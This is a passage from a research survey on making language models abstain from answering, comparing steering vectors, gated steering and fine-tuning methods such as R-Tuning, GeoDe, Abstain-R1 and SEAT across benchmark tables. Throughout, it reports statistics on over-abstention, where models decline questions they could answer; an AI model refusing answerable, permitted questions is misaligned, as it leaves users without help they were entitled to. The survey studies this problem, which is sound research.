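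Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, ran a similar test on retrieval systems, which give a model several documents to answer from. For each of 2,391 questions, they made three sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, one lacked it, and one contained two conflicting answers. They also replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so the models couldn't answer from memory.

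Their steering test used only 80 examples, 40 with missing answers and 40 with conflicting ones. They added vectors at every layer, always at a strength of 1, and counted how often the reply correctly reported the problem. Steering helped several models, mostly at the middle to late layers, but hurt at the last layers, especially in Granite-3.1-8B. Two models without the necessary training always gave an answer, with or without steering.

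None of the 80 examples was answerable, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have looked good on the 40 questions with missing answers. With only 80 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and picking the best of many layers inflates the best result. The test is therefore weak evidence of control, and it provides no evidence of transfer because the examples came from the same benchmark as the vectors.

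The study is more useful for comparing where in the model detection and steering work best. Classifiers usually did best on the full residual stream, but steering worked best on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. The best place to detect whether the documents are sufficient may therefore differ from the best place to change how the model responds.

Huq and colleagues also tested detection on RAGTruth, a set of more natural retrieval examples. Without further training, classifiers from four models were 84% to 92% accurate. Their macro-averaged F1 scores were only 0.63 to 0.65, which suggests that one class was rare and the classifiers handled it poorly.

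### Vectors from image questions and mathematics

*Dr. No*, which uses the graded gate described earlier, provides the most direct test of selectivity on new data. Its method identifies sparse-autoencoder latents that are more active when a model rightly abstains, and others that are more active when it answers correctly. At every token of the prompt, it then adds the directions of three abstention latents and subtracts those of three correct-answer latents.

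For LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images, the latents come from modified questions in the dataset GQA. There are 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones, in equal numbers of four types:

- a question paired with the wrong image
- a question about an object that isn't in the image
- a question with a false premise
- a question whose correct answer is missing from the options

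For Qwen3.5-2B, the latents come from 40,000 synthetic math problems, half of them unsolvable. In both cases, the method uses only unanswerable questions on which the unsteered model abstained and answerable ones it got right, so the contrast reflects the model's actual behavior as well as the correct behavior.

These questions also set the gate. Its midpoint is halfway between the average latent activity on declined questions and on answered ones, and its width is a quarter of the gap between those averages. A typical declined question therefore gets 88% of the full steering strength, and a typical answered one gets 12%. In a new domain, these shares depend on how active the latents are.

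The paper compares this with two simpler kinds of steering, one using a vector built from raw activations without a sparse autoencoder and the other using the added constant from the previous section. It also tests selective answering with several confidence measures.

| Test | Unsteered | Best confidence method | Constant added | Raw-activation vector | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
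| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 24.6 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 49.4 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 54.9 | 39.6 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| Three math datasets | 71.1 | 76.1 | not reported | not reported | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 61.1 | 61.1 | not reported | not reported | 59.9 |

UNK-VQA and MM-UPD are sets of multiple-choice questions about images, and the last two rows are from AbstentionBench. The MM-UPD scores are the percentage of question pairs in which the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. The other scores are harmonic means of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which are low if either accuracy is low. For example, prompting LLaVA to abstain when necessary raised its accuracy on unanswerable UNK-VQA questions to 93.8% but cut its accuracy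 on answerable ones to 6.1%, for a harmonic mean of 11.5. Both kinds of score penalize a model that abstains on every question, so they test whether it abstains selectively.

On UNK-VQA, steering with latents raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose by 3.5 points. Steering with random latents gave almost no improvement, so the choice of latents matters.

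The paper reports results for steering with latents and for moving the threshold with an added constant, each at a range of strengths. Steering with latents is clearly more selective at mild settings, but this advantage nearly vanishes at stronger ones. At about 31% accuracy on answerable questions, steering with latents gets 50.3% of unanswerable ones right and the added constant gets 43.3%. At about 29.5%, the figures are 54.4% and 53.8%.

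The MM-UPD results depend on why the question is unanswerable. Latents did best when the question didn't fit the image. When the options didn't fit the question, they improved on the unsteered model by 8.3 points but did worse than the best confidence method. When only the correct option was missing, they also did worse than the added constant, so the vector was no better here at selecting when to abstain than a threshold shift would be.

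That failure is surprising because a quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the latents had this defect. *Dr. No* suggests that the model has to check the list of options in these cases, since the image and question still imply a sensible answer. Another possible reason is that the questions were selected by how the model behaved. If LLaVA rarely abstained when the correct option was missing, few such questions would have remained in the contrast set.

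The effect of steering may also depend more on the test dataset than on the contrast set used to build the vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports this for Gemma-3 12B, steered to write reasoning that reflects how it reached its answer. Although this result isn't about abstention, it suggests that the contrast set may not be to blame for every failure on new data.

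The image experiments also don't test whether the full method works unchanged on a new dataset. The latents came from GQA, but the researchers tuned the layer and strength separately on validation questions suited to each dataset, choosing layer 24 and strength 5 for UNK-VQA and layer 16 and strength 2 for MM-UPD. A user in a new domain couldn't do this without labeled questions. The paper's tests of individual components don't include a version without the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

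The AbstentionBench results are the best evidence here for selectivity on new datasets, though only within math, because the researchers chose all the settings on the synthetic math problems. Across three other math datasets, steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered it on answerable ones only from 71.3% to 69.2%. Withholding answers based on token probabilities gave 84.9% and 68.9%. The paper doesn't report the added constant for this test, so we don't know how much of the gain a threshold shift would have produced.

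MuSiQue is a larger change, from math problems to questions about several documents. Steering slightly lowered the harmonic mean there, from 61.1 to 59.9. According to the paper, the model can tell that a MuSiQue question is unanswerable only after combining several facts, but the method reads activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has done so.

Lavi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this explanation. These researchers also read activations before the reply, and directions from both MuSiQue and SQuAD classified about 77% of MuSiQue questions correctly in Llama-3-8B. Their versions of the questions may have been easier, and their models were larger than Qwen3.5-2B. But it is also possible that the information was available before the reply and that latents chosen on math problems didn't capture it.

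### Wording, format, language and reasoning mode

*Dr. No* also tested whether steering depends on how the abstention option is worded. On UNK-VQA, replacing "Unanswerable" with "No listed answer is supported by the image" made little difference, and the harmonic mean rose from 35.1 to 38.4 under steering.

The paper's results for the wording "The image does not provide enough information" are inconsistent. It reports that steering raised the harmonic mean of the two accuracies from 34.8 to 38.4, but the accuracies it lists give 38.4 without steering (32.9% and 46.1%) and 36.4 with steering (25.6% and 63.0%). If the accuracies are right, steering made the trade-off between them worse with this wording.

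Huq and colleagues found that small changes in wording hardly affected their classifiers' accuracy, but putting the question before the documents instead of after them lowered it. Adding documents also made detection harder. For Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained on prompts with five documents was 84% accurate on such prompts but 68% on prompts with twenty. Training on twenty-document prompts raised accuracy on them only to 72%, so most of the drop came from the longer prompts being harder, not from a failure to transfer. A gate that reads the end of the prompt would face the same problems, but Huq and colleagues didn't test steering on these altered prompts.

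None of these papers tests a vector built from free answers on multiple-choice questions, or the reverse. The image experiments used multiple-choice questions with an explicit option to abstain, both to find the latents and to test steering. Lavi and colleagues chose their directions for making "un" more likely as the first token, so those directions might work less well when the right reply is the letter D.

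The papers also don't test selective abstention within long answers. A good biography of an obscure player might give the team and leave out a birth date the model doesn't know, but the evaluations label each reply as a whole. The math replies in *Dr. No* could be up to 1,024 tokens long, but a judge decided only whether the model had abstained or given the right answer.

Transfer between languages is also untested, and *Dr. No* warns that the effects may be uneven for languages with little training data.

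The evidence on reasoning modes is better, but it comes from a single model. When Itai and colleagues switched written reasoning on and off in Qwen3-4B, over-abstention was almost as consistent between the two modes as abstention, with a correlation of 0.93, so steering's unwanted effect persisted along with the wanted one. Steering can also change the reasoning itself. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong date. The steered model noted in its reasoning that there were several bills, and it asked which one the user meant. These experiments didn't involve a new dataset, so they don't show whether steering would still work if the dataset and reasoning mode both changed.

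## How far fine-tuned abstention carries to new domains

A fixed steering vector pushes the model towards abstention on every question and needs a gate to be selective, whereas fine-tuning can teach the model to treat known and unknown questions differently. Researchers disagree about whether the model still makes this distinction outside the training data. In published tests, fine-tuned models usually still abstain in new domains, but they often decline many more questions that they could have answered.

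### How R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a method that later papers often use as a baseline. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with the correct one.
2. Put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and the others in an "uncertain" set.
3. For each question, write a training example that contains the question, the correct answer and a line asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
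4. Train the model to reproduce the answers and the statements of certainty.
5. In use, let the model answer, add the same line, and see whether it continues with "sure" or "unsure". The system can then withhold the unsure answers.

A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces each correct answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 refusal phrases. Its target for the Wilson Brown question might be "It is not known". Zhang and colleagues prefer the first version because it keeps all the correct answers. But that version also trains the model to state facts it hadn't already learned, and Wen and colleagues cite work in which training on such facts increased the risk of hallucination.

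### Why a trained model needs no separate gate

In the simple model used earlier, steering adds a constant to a question's abstention score, s = w · x + b. Training changes w and b themselves, so the score becomes

(w + Δw) · x + (b + Δb) = s + Δw · x + Δb

The term Δw · x depends on the question, so training can change the order of the scores.

Suppose an untrained model's score is its ignorance number plus half its topic number. The LeBron James question, at (1, 5), and the question about an invented city, at (3, 1), then both score 3.5. A fixed push changes both scores by the same amount, so it can't separate them. Training could cut the weight on the topic to zero, which would give scores of 1 and 3, and set the threshold at 2. This would in effect build the gate into the weights, and the model would decline only the question about the invented city.

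Training can also fail here because it strengthens any feature that separates the training examples. If most of the unknown questions are about basketball, the model may learn to decline basketball questions. Even a model that learned to use only the ignorance number could fail in a new domain. In the invented domains from the section on steering strength, the ignorance number starts above the threshold of 2 for both medical questions and below it for both multiple-choice questions, so the trained model makes the same mistakes as the fixed push and the gate.

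### R-Tuning on new subjects

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on two datasets. ParaRel has questions about simple facts, such as a person's citizenship, in 31 categories. They trained the models on 15 categories and kept the other 16 for the out-of-domain test. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which they divided in half.

Their main measure, average precision, is high when ranking answers by the model's confidence puts correct ones above wrong ones, but it also rises when the model gets more questions right.

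On familiar ParaRel categories, R-Tuning scored 93 to 94 out of 100, less than half a point above ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. On new categories it scored 69 to 77, which was 13 points above ordinary fine-tuning in the largest model and 1 point above in the smallest, but 3 points below in the middle one. On new MMLU subjects it was 10 and 2 points better in the two larger models and 1 point worse in the smallest.

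Zhang and colleagues also trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning beat the baseline by 1 to 5 points, and they conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. This is thin evidence for such a broad claim, because R-Tuning's confidence combined the answer's probability with the statement of certainty, while the baseline used only the answer's probability. The new dataset was also fairly similar to the training sets, since its questions come with a passage, as they do in one of those sets.

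The appendix is more informative about transfer. For R-Tuning-R, it gives the share of questions the trained model answers, as well as the untrained model's accuracy on all questions and on those the trained model answers. If we count a question as known when the untrained model got it right, these figures imply the following rates on ParaRel:

| Model size | Abstention rate, familiar categories | Abstention rate, new categories | Over-abstention rate, familiar categories | Over-abstention rate, new categories |
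|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 80% | 69% | 12% | 37% |
| 7 billion | 80% | 84% | 16% | 49% |
| 13 billion | 84% | 86% | 17% | 40% |

Over-abstention more than doubled on new categories in all three models, although abstention on unknown questions seemed to transfer perfectly in the two larger ones. The sensitivity d′ fell from about 1.9 or 2.0 on familiar categories to between 0.8 and 1.3 on new ones, so the models became worse at separating known from unknown questions, beyond any shift in their threshold for abstaining.

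On MMLU, the largest model did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but it didn't do well on either. It declined 68% of unknown and 43% of known questions in familiar subjects, compared with 65% and 37% in new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on three sets of unanswerable questions, including questions about made-up concepts and questions that contradict common sense. Models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. These tests had no answerable questions, so they don't measure over-abstention.

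### Why researchers disagree about transfer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, compared 11 existing ways to make models abstain. Fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals was among the stronger ones. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fine-tuned ChatGPT correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 75% of the time, more often than with any other method. But on Knowledge Crosswords, which requires combining several facts, the fine-tuned model abstained on every question. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which were so hard that the model should have abstained on most of them.

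That failure happened within a single task, so it doesn't show poor transfer. The finding of poor transfer that Wen and colleagues cite is in the paper's appendix. Feng also co-wrote their survey, so the survey doesn't independently confirm the finding.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Average precision and over-abstention rate measure different things, so R-Tuning can keep a higher average precision than a baseline in a new domain while its over-abstention rate more than doubles. The training data could also cause poor transfer in at least three ways.

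The first is the mix of known and unknown questions. Take the bell curves from the earlier example, with average scores of −0.75 for known questions and +0.75 for unknown ones. A model trained to make as few wrong decisions as possible abstains when

1.5 s + log(π / (1 − π)) > 0

where π is the share of unknown questions in the training data. With equal numbers of each, it declines 77% of unknown and 23% of known questions. If 80% of the training questions are unknown, it declines 95% and 57%, although it separates the two groups equally well. It then takes this threshold to every new domain, including ones where it knows most of the answers.

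R-Tuning-R's results on MMLU fit this pattern. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model got about 27% of questions right in the familiar subjects, so roughly three-quarters of its training targets would have been refusals. After fine-tuning, it answered only 10% of questions in those subjects and 13% in new ones.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied the share of known questions in the training set while keeping the total at 20,000. As that share rose, the trained models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time.

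Wrong labels are another possible cause. R-Tuning tests the model on each question only once, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter model got 21% of the MMLU questions right before training, worse than random guessing among four options, so its "certain" set must have been mostly lucky guesses. After training, it answered 6% of the questions, and only 22% of those answers were right.

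The wording of the training examples could matter too. Wen and colleagues note that training sets for abstention tend to use only a few formats for questions and replies, and suggest more variety. A model trained on one-line trivia questions and a stock refusal might associate refusing with the format as well as with not knowing the answer.

Varied wording alone may not be enough for abstention to carry over to new kinds of questions, however. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 2.5% of the replies in a general fine-tuning dataset with abstentions in many different phrasings. They used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a behavior, to choose examples relevant to questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. Abstention increased most on these two kinds of questions, and much less on subjective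 questions and questions with missing context. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training is well targeted, but it also means that learning to abstain for one reason does little to increase abstention for some other reasons.

### Filtering the training questions by hidden states

An and colleagues propose a method called GeoDe to deal with the wrong labels. They train a probe on the activations from 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary, and the distance of a new question from it is

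|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. They apply the probe to the remaining TriviaQA training questions and keep only the 25% farthest from the boundary. The model then learns to give the correct answer to questions on the known side and to reply "I don't know" to those on the other side.

The reason to train on questions far from the probe's boundary is that the probe is least reliable near it. Among the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, it ranked known and unknown ones barely better than chance. Training on the farthest questions instead of the nearest raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.2 to 77.6 on TriviaQA and from 58.0 to 61.6 on Natural Questions.

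Each score combines two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown questions, so a model has to do both well to score high. The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning and with a prompt that tells the untrained model to abstain when uncertain. Only TriviaQA was in the training data.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
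| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

SciQ has science exam questions, and SimpleQA has questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because they depend on how many of the questions the model can answer correctly.

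R-Tuning beat the prompt by 12 to 26 points on TriviaQA, but in five of the six out-of-domain comparisons it led by less than 2 points or not at all. The exception was Llama on SciQ, where the prompted model hardly ever abstained when it should have. GeoDe beat R-Tuning in every comparison. On the new datasets, its lead was about 5 points for Llama but only 0.5 to 3 points for Qwen.

A simpler filter achieves part of GeoDe's gain. An and colleagues also trained Qwen on questions that it got either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. The resulting model scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, about halfway between R-Tuning and GeoDe. Neither filter removes a topic imbalance, and GeoDe might make it worse if the questions farthest from the boundary have the most obvious topic cues.

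A test with retrieved documents gives a better idea of over-abstention than the F1 scores alone. The documents contained the right answer, and a model without abstention training answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. R-Tuning cut the wrong answers to 11.8% and the correct ones to 61.0%. Both versions of GeoDe cut the wrong answers to 9.2%, but correct answers fell to 51.5% when its probe read the end of the question and to 55.8% when it read the end of the model's answer. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply over-abstention rates of just under 20% for R-Tuning and about 30% and 23% for the two versions of GeoDe.

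Other tuned models have over-abstained more in this kind of setting. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models tuned to abstain with Trust-Align on a benchmark where they can use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Before tuning, the model had correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions it now declined. The 7-billion-parameter model had similar results.

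An and colleagues also tested new kinds of unanswerable questions. On questions about invented entities, Qwen abstained about 94% of the time with GeoDe, up from 78% with R-Tuning. On questions that contradict common sense, the rates were similar, at 68% with R-Tuning and 68% to 71% with GeoDe. An and colleagues suggest that familiar concepts give the model an illusion of knowledge, which would also make it likely to answer the question about the year LeBron James won Wimbledon instead of abstaining.

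### Rewarding a model for explaining what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, which DeepSeek-V3 had written for questions from 12 of the AbstentionBench datasets. They then applied reinforcement learning on math questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. Besides a point for the right format, the rewards were:

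| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

A second language model judged the explanations. Under these rewards, a wrong guess on an answerable question, such as the birthday of an obscure but real player, earns more than abstaining. The model therefore learns to abstain when a question is flawed, but not when it lacks the answer to a sound question.

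Liang and colleagues tested the model on Abstain-Test and on three sources absent from training. Abstain-Test draws on the same datasets as the worked examples, plus a test set of math questions. The over-abstention rates below are for all answerable questions, whether or not the model knows the answer.

| Test | Abstention rate before and after training | Over-abstention rate before and after training |
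|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| PopQA | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |
| Questions about Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| MMLU | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |

The very large gain on Abstain-Test mostly disappeared on the new sources, though training clearly helped on PopQA. On Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, the model declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones. Some of those refusals were sensible, since it got only about 20% of the answerable questions right. On MMLU, abstention increased according to the paper's text but fell slightly according to its table. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, never abstained on the unanswerable MMLU questions.

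Liang and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option from the MMLU and Carnatic music questions, which were multiple-choice. The model could still abstain in its own words, as the prompt instructed, but only by ignoring the listed options. The lack of a gain on MMLU may therefore be due to the format as much as the subjects.

Results also varied by subject within Abstain-Test. In math, the abstention rate rose from 6% to 69%, over-abstention fell from 4.5% to 0.4%, and the model got more answerable questions right. In world knowledge, the abstention rate rose from 21% to 59%, but over-abstention rose from 22% to 39%. Over-abstention increased in five of the eight subject areas. The best results came in the area that the reinforcement learning had covered.

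The penalty for needless abstention mattered a lot. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. The supervised examples mattered less for abstention. A model trained only with the math rewards declined 65.1% of unanswerable and 12.5% of answerable questions, a better separation than the full method achieved. However, it rarely explained correctly what was missing, and a large part of Abstain-Test is math, the domain it was trained on.

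### Later training can erase abstention

A model that abstains well may lose this ability when fine-tuned for another purpose. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts, either invented or taken from news in the first half of 2025. They then asked questions the models had no way of answering.

Before this training, the models reliably abstained on unfamiliar facts. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human judges found no appropriate abstentions for either model on any of the three sets of new facts. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, preserved abstention on at most 15% of questions. In one example, Llama at first abstained when asked whose death a cardinal had announced in April 2025. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

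R-Tuning didn't prevent the loss of abstention, since models trained with it abstained on 0% to 19% of the questions. But Shen and colleagues used it while training the models to memorize new facts, which is not its original purpose. Mixing in questions that the model should decline preserved abstention on 49% to 81% of the questions.

Shen and colleagues think that training moves the activations of questions it was never meant to affect. They support this with a bound, which in simplified form is

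change in abstention ≤ C × average movement of the activations

where C is a constant and the average covers questions the model should decline. A large loss of abstention is therefore impossible unless the final activations move a lot. The reverse doesn't follow, because activations could move a long way without affecting abstention.

SEAT limits this movement in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the real one, and penalizes the model if its predictions on the copy differ from the original model's. If we taught a model a new fact about LeBron James, the copy might be about Wilson Brown, and the model should respond to it as it did before.

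With SEAT, the models learned the new facts almost perfectly and still abstained on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Llama trained on one of the invented sets abstained on 81% with only the frozen weights, 63% with only the penalty, and 95% with both. Models trained on one set of invented facts also abstained on 91% to 96% of questions about another set. They still answered about 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly, so they weren't declining everything.

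Later training could also break a steering vector or a gate. Shen and colleagues plotted Llama's activations along a few directions that had separated familiar from unfamiliar facts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped. The information might survive in directions the plot doesn't show, but an operator couldn't be sure the old vector still worked.

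## Plain steering against fine-tuning on held-out concepts

Most studies test either steering or fine-tuning, each with its own models, questions and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) is an early direct comparison. It used steering, fine-tuning and prompting to make the same models refuse a concept, then tested whether they also refused narrower concepts without refusing neighboring ones. The steering was plain, meaning it acted only while the model ran and left the weights unchanged.

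The SELECT benchmark tests whether models refuse questions about assigned harmless topics, such as rivers. The models usually know the answers, so it doesn't test whether they abstain when they don't know.

### A tree of concepts

SELECT takes its concepts from YAGO 4.5, a public database of things and the relations between them. Vasisht and colleagues started with five broad categories (products, people, places, organizations and creative works) and followed "is a" links downwards for up to six levels. For each of the lowest categories, they added up to five examples, such as the Nile for rivers. This gave 394 concepts. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each, 30 of them for testing.

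Each test makes a model refuse one concept and then measures three rates. If the concept is rivers, these are:

- Refusal rate: the share of questions about rivers that the model refuses.
- Generalization: the share of questions about descendants of the concept, such as the Nile, that it refuses.
- Specificity: the share of questions about siblings and ancestors, such as oceans and bodies of water, that it does not refuse.

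Generalization plays the role of the abstention rate on new questions, and 100% minus specificity plays the role of the over-abstention rate.

A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" and doesn't then answer at length. This rule matched human labels on 93.8% of 934 replies. Even a garbled reply about oceans improves a method's specificity, because specificity doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

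### Setting up steering and fine-tuning

The steering uses the gated design of Lee and colleagues, with a concept vector as the gate. For rivers, the set-up has five steps:

1. Take 15 questions about rivers and 5 about descendants such as the Nile. Take another 20 unrelated questions, including 5 about the parent and sibling concepts.
2. Pair related with unrelated questions, subtract their activations at the last token, and find the main direction of these differences at each layer. This is the concept vector.
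3. Use a few held-back pairs to choose up to three layers where the concept vector best separates related from unrelated questions, and set a threshold for each.
4. Build a refusal vector from 128 pairs of harmful and harmless questions, with the start of a refusal or of a helpful reply already filled in.
5. Choose the layers and strength for the refusal vector by trial and error, until the model refuses more than 90% of 40 harmless questions.

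The refusal vector therefore comes from safety data, with no examples about rivers. It still works, which fits Son and colleagues' finding that a safety direction can increase refusals on harmless prompts.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Vasisht and colleagues wrote eight refusals for each of 40 questions, 20 about the concept and 20 about its descendants. They mixed these 320 examples with 1,600 ordinary answers to questions from outside that branch of the tree, and trained with LoRA. They trained a second version further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two replies to the same question. In the 960 DPO pairs, the preferred reply was the refusal for questions about the concept and its descendants, and the answer for other questions.

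Fine-tuning had an advantage in the generalization test. Half of the refusal examples used for fine-tuning were about descendants, compared with a quarter of the related questions used for the gate. The tree contains at most five individual rivers, so 20 training questions could cover all of them. The test questions about the Nile would then be new, but the model might already have learned to refuse other questions about it.

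### Results for single concepts

The table gives the percentages for refusal rate, generalization and specificity, in that order.

| Model | Steering | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.6 / 53.2 / 90.8 | 86.4 / 78.3 / 70.7 | 74.0 / 53.1 / 84.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.7 / 63.3 / 84.2 | 90.4 / 84.8 / 58.9 | 49.3 / 30.4 / 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 / 69.0 / 79.2 | 82.2 / 76.3 / 69.6 | 70.2 / 67.4 / 75.5 |
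| Mistral 7B | 89.7 / 57.4 / 91.3 | 87.9 / 78.2 / 77.7 | 58.7 / 33.5 / 90.3 |
| Average | 87.2 / 60.7 / 86.4 | 86.7 / 79.4 / 69.2 | 63.1 / 46.1 / 85.1 |

On the assigned concept, steering and SFT were equally effective on average, though steering was 15 points ahead in Llama and 11 points behind in the larger Gemma model. Vasisht and colleagues report that prompting and steering beat fine-tuning by about 10 points here, but only because they average SFT with the DPO version, which refused much less often.

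The methods differed more on descendants. Refusals fell by 26 points with steering and by 21 to 23 points with the two kinds of prompt, but by only 7 with SFT. In Llama, refusals under steering and prompting were 20 to 60 points lower for descendants five steps away from the concept than for those one step away, while refusals under fine-tuning stayed level or rose with distance.

When a steered model answers a question about a descendant, such as the Nile, the gate probably stayed closed, because the refusal vector is strong enough to make the model refuse almost any question. Gaps in the models' knowledge don't explain most of the failures. Vasisht and colleagues asked each model whether the narrower concept was a type or instance of the broader one, and for most models and techniques, only about 35% of the failures involved concepts where the model got this wrong.

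### Different points on the same trade-off

SFT refused more questions about descendants than steering did, but it also refused more questions about siblings and ancestors (31%, compared with 14%). Vasisht and colleagues compare methods by the gap between generalization and specificity, which averaged 26 points for steering and 10 for SFT. They therefore conclude that SFT offers the best trade-off, and they take steering's larger gap as a sign that it over-refuses.

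Neither conclusion follows from the gap. A model that refused half of all questions at random would have a gap of zero. Steering's gap is large because it refuses too few descendants, and it over-refuses less than half as often as SFT.

Adding the two percentages is a better measure, since random refusal then scores 100 and perfect refusal 200. Steering scores 147 on average and SFT 149. SFT is ahead by 5 points in the smaller Gemma model and 7 in Mistral, while steering is ahead by 4 in the larger Gemma model and 2 in Llama. The sensitivity d′, computed from the same percentages, is higher for steering in all four models, but never by more than 0.1. The differences are small and the ranking depends on the measure, so there is little reason to prefer either method for its ability to distinguish questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

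The two methods differ mainly in how readily they make the model refuse. If the bell-curve model from earlier holds, loosening the gate until steering's specificity fell to SFT's 69% would raise its generalization to about 81%, compared with 79% for SFT. This is a rough projection, because Vasisht and colleagues didn't try other gate thresholds.

In the table, steering and SFT + DPO over-refuse at nearly the same rate, with average specificity of 86% and 85%, but steering refuses 61% of questions about descendants and SFT + DPO only 46%. Whether steering beats fine-tuning on this test therefore depends on the fine-tuning method. The model also matters. GPT-4o, given instructions and six worked examples in its prompt, reached 80% generalization and 95% specificity, a better combination than steering or fine-tuning achieved in any of the smaller models.

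For most pairs of techniques, results were also only weakly correlated across concepts (rank correlation below 0.5). Steering and fine-tuning may therefore fail on partly different topics, a difference that can't be seen in average scores.

### The order reverses on combined concepts

SELECT also has 156 combined concepts, such as "consuming alcoholic beverages in parks" or "books about people". A model has to refuse the combination but still discuss each part. For example, a model that refuses questions about bodies of water in England should also refuse questions about rivers in London, but not questions about England in general or bodies of water in Africa.

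On these concepts, steering had the smallest gap of any technique and SFT had the largest. The averages for the four open models show why. The last column gives the criterion c, which is lower when a method refuses more readily.

| Method and concepts | Generalization | Specificity | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, single | 60.7% | 86.4% | 26 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| Steering, combined | 72.8% | 63.7% | 10 | 0.96 | −0.13 |
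| SFT, single | 79.4% | 69.2% | 10 | 1.32 | −0.16 |
| SFT, combined | 90.4% | 47.7% | 43 | 1.24 | −0.68 |

Both methods refused more readily on combined concepts, with c falling by about 0.5 for each. Steering had been refusing too little, so the shift brought its two error rates close together. SFT had already been refusing slightly too much, and the shift made it refuse more than half of the questions about siblings and ancestors.

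Steering did better here at keeping the model useful on neighboring topics, but it didn't separate the two groups of questions better than SFT did. Generalization and specificity sum to 137 for steering and 138 for SFT, and d′ is higher for SFT in three of the four models. SFT's training on descendants could account for part of that lead.

### Refusing rivers and admitting ignorance

SELECT requires a model to detect the topic, which is a distraction when deciding whether to abstain, as the contrast-set examples showed. SFT's high generalization on SELECT could therefore be a warning sign, because it suggests that fine-tuning spreads refusal widely within a subject, perhaps to questions the model can answer.

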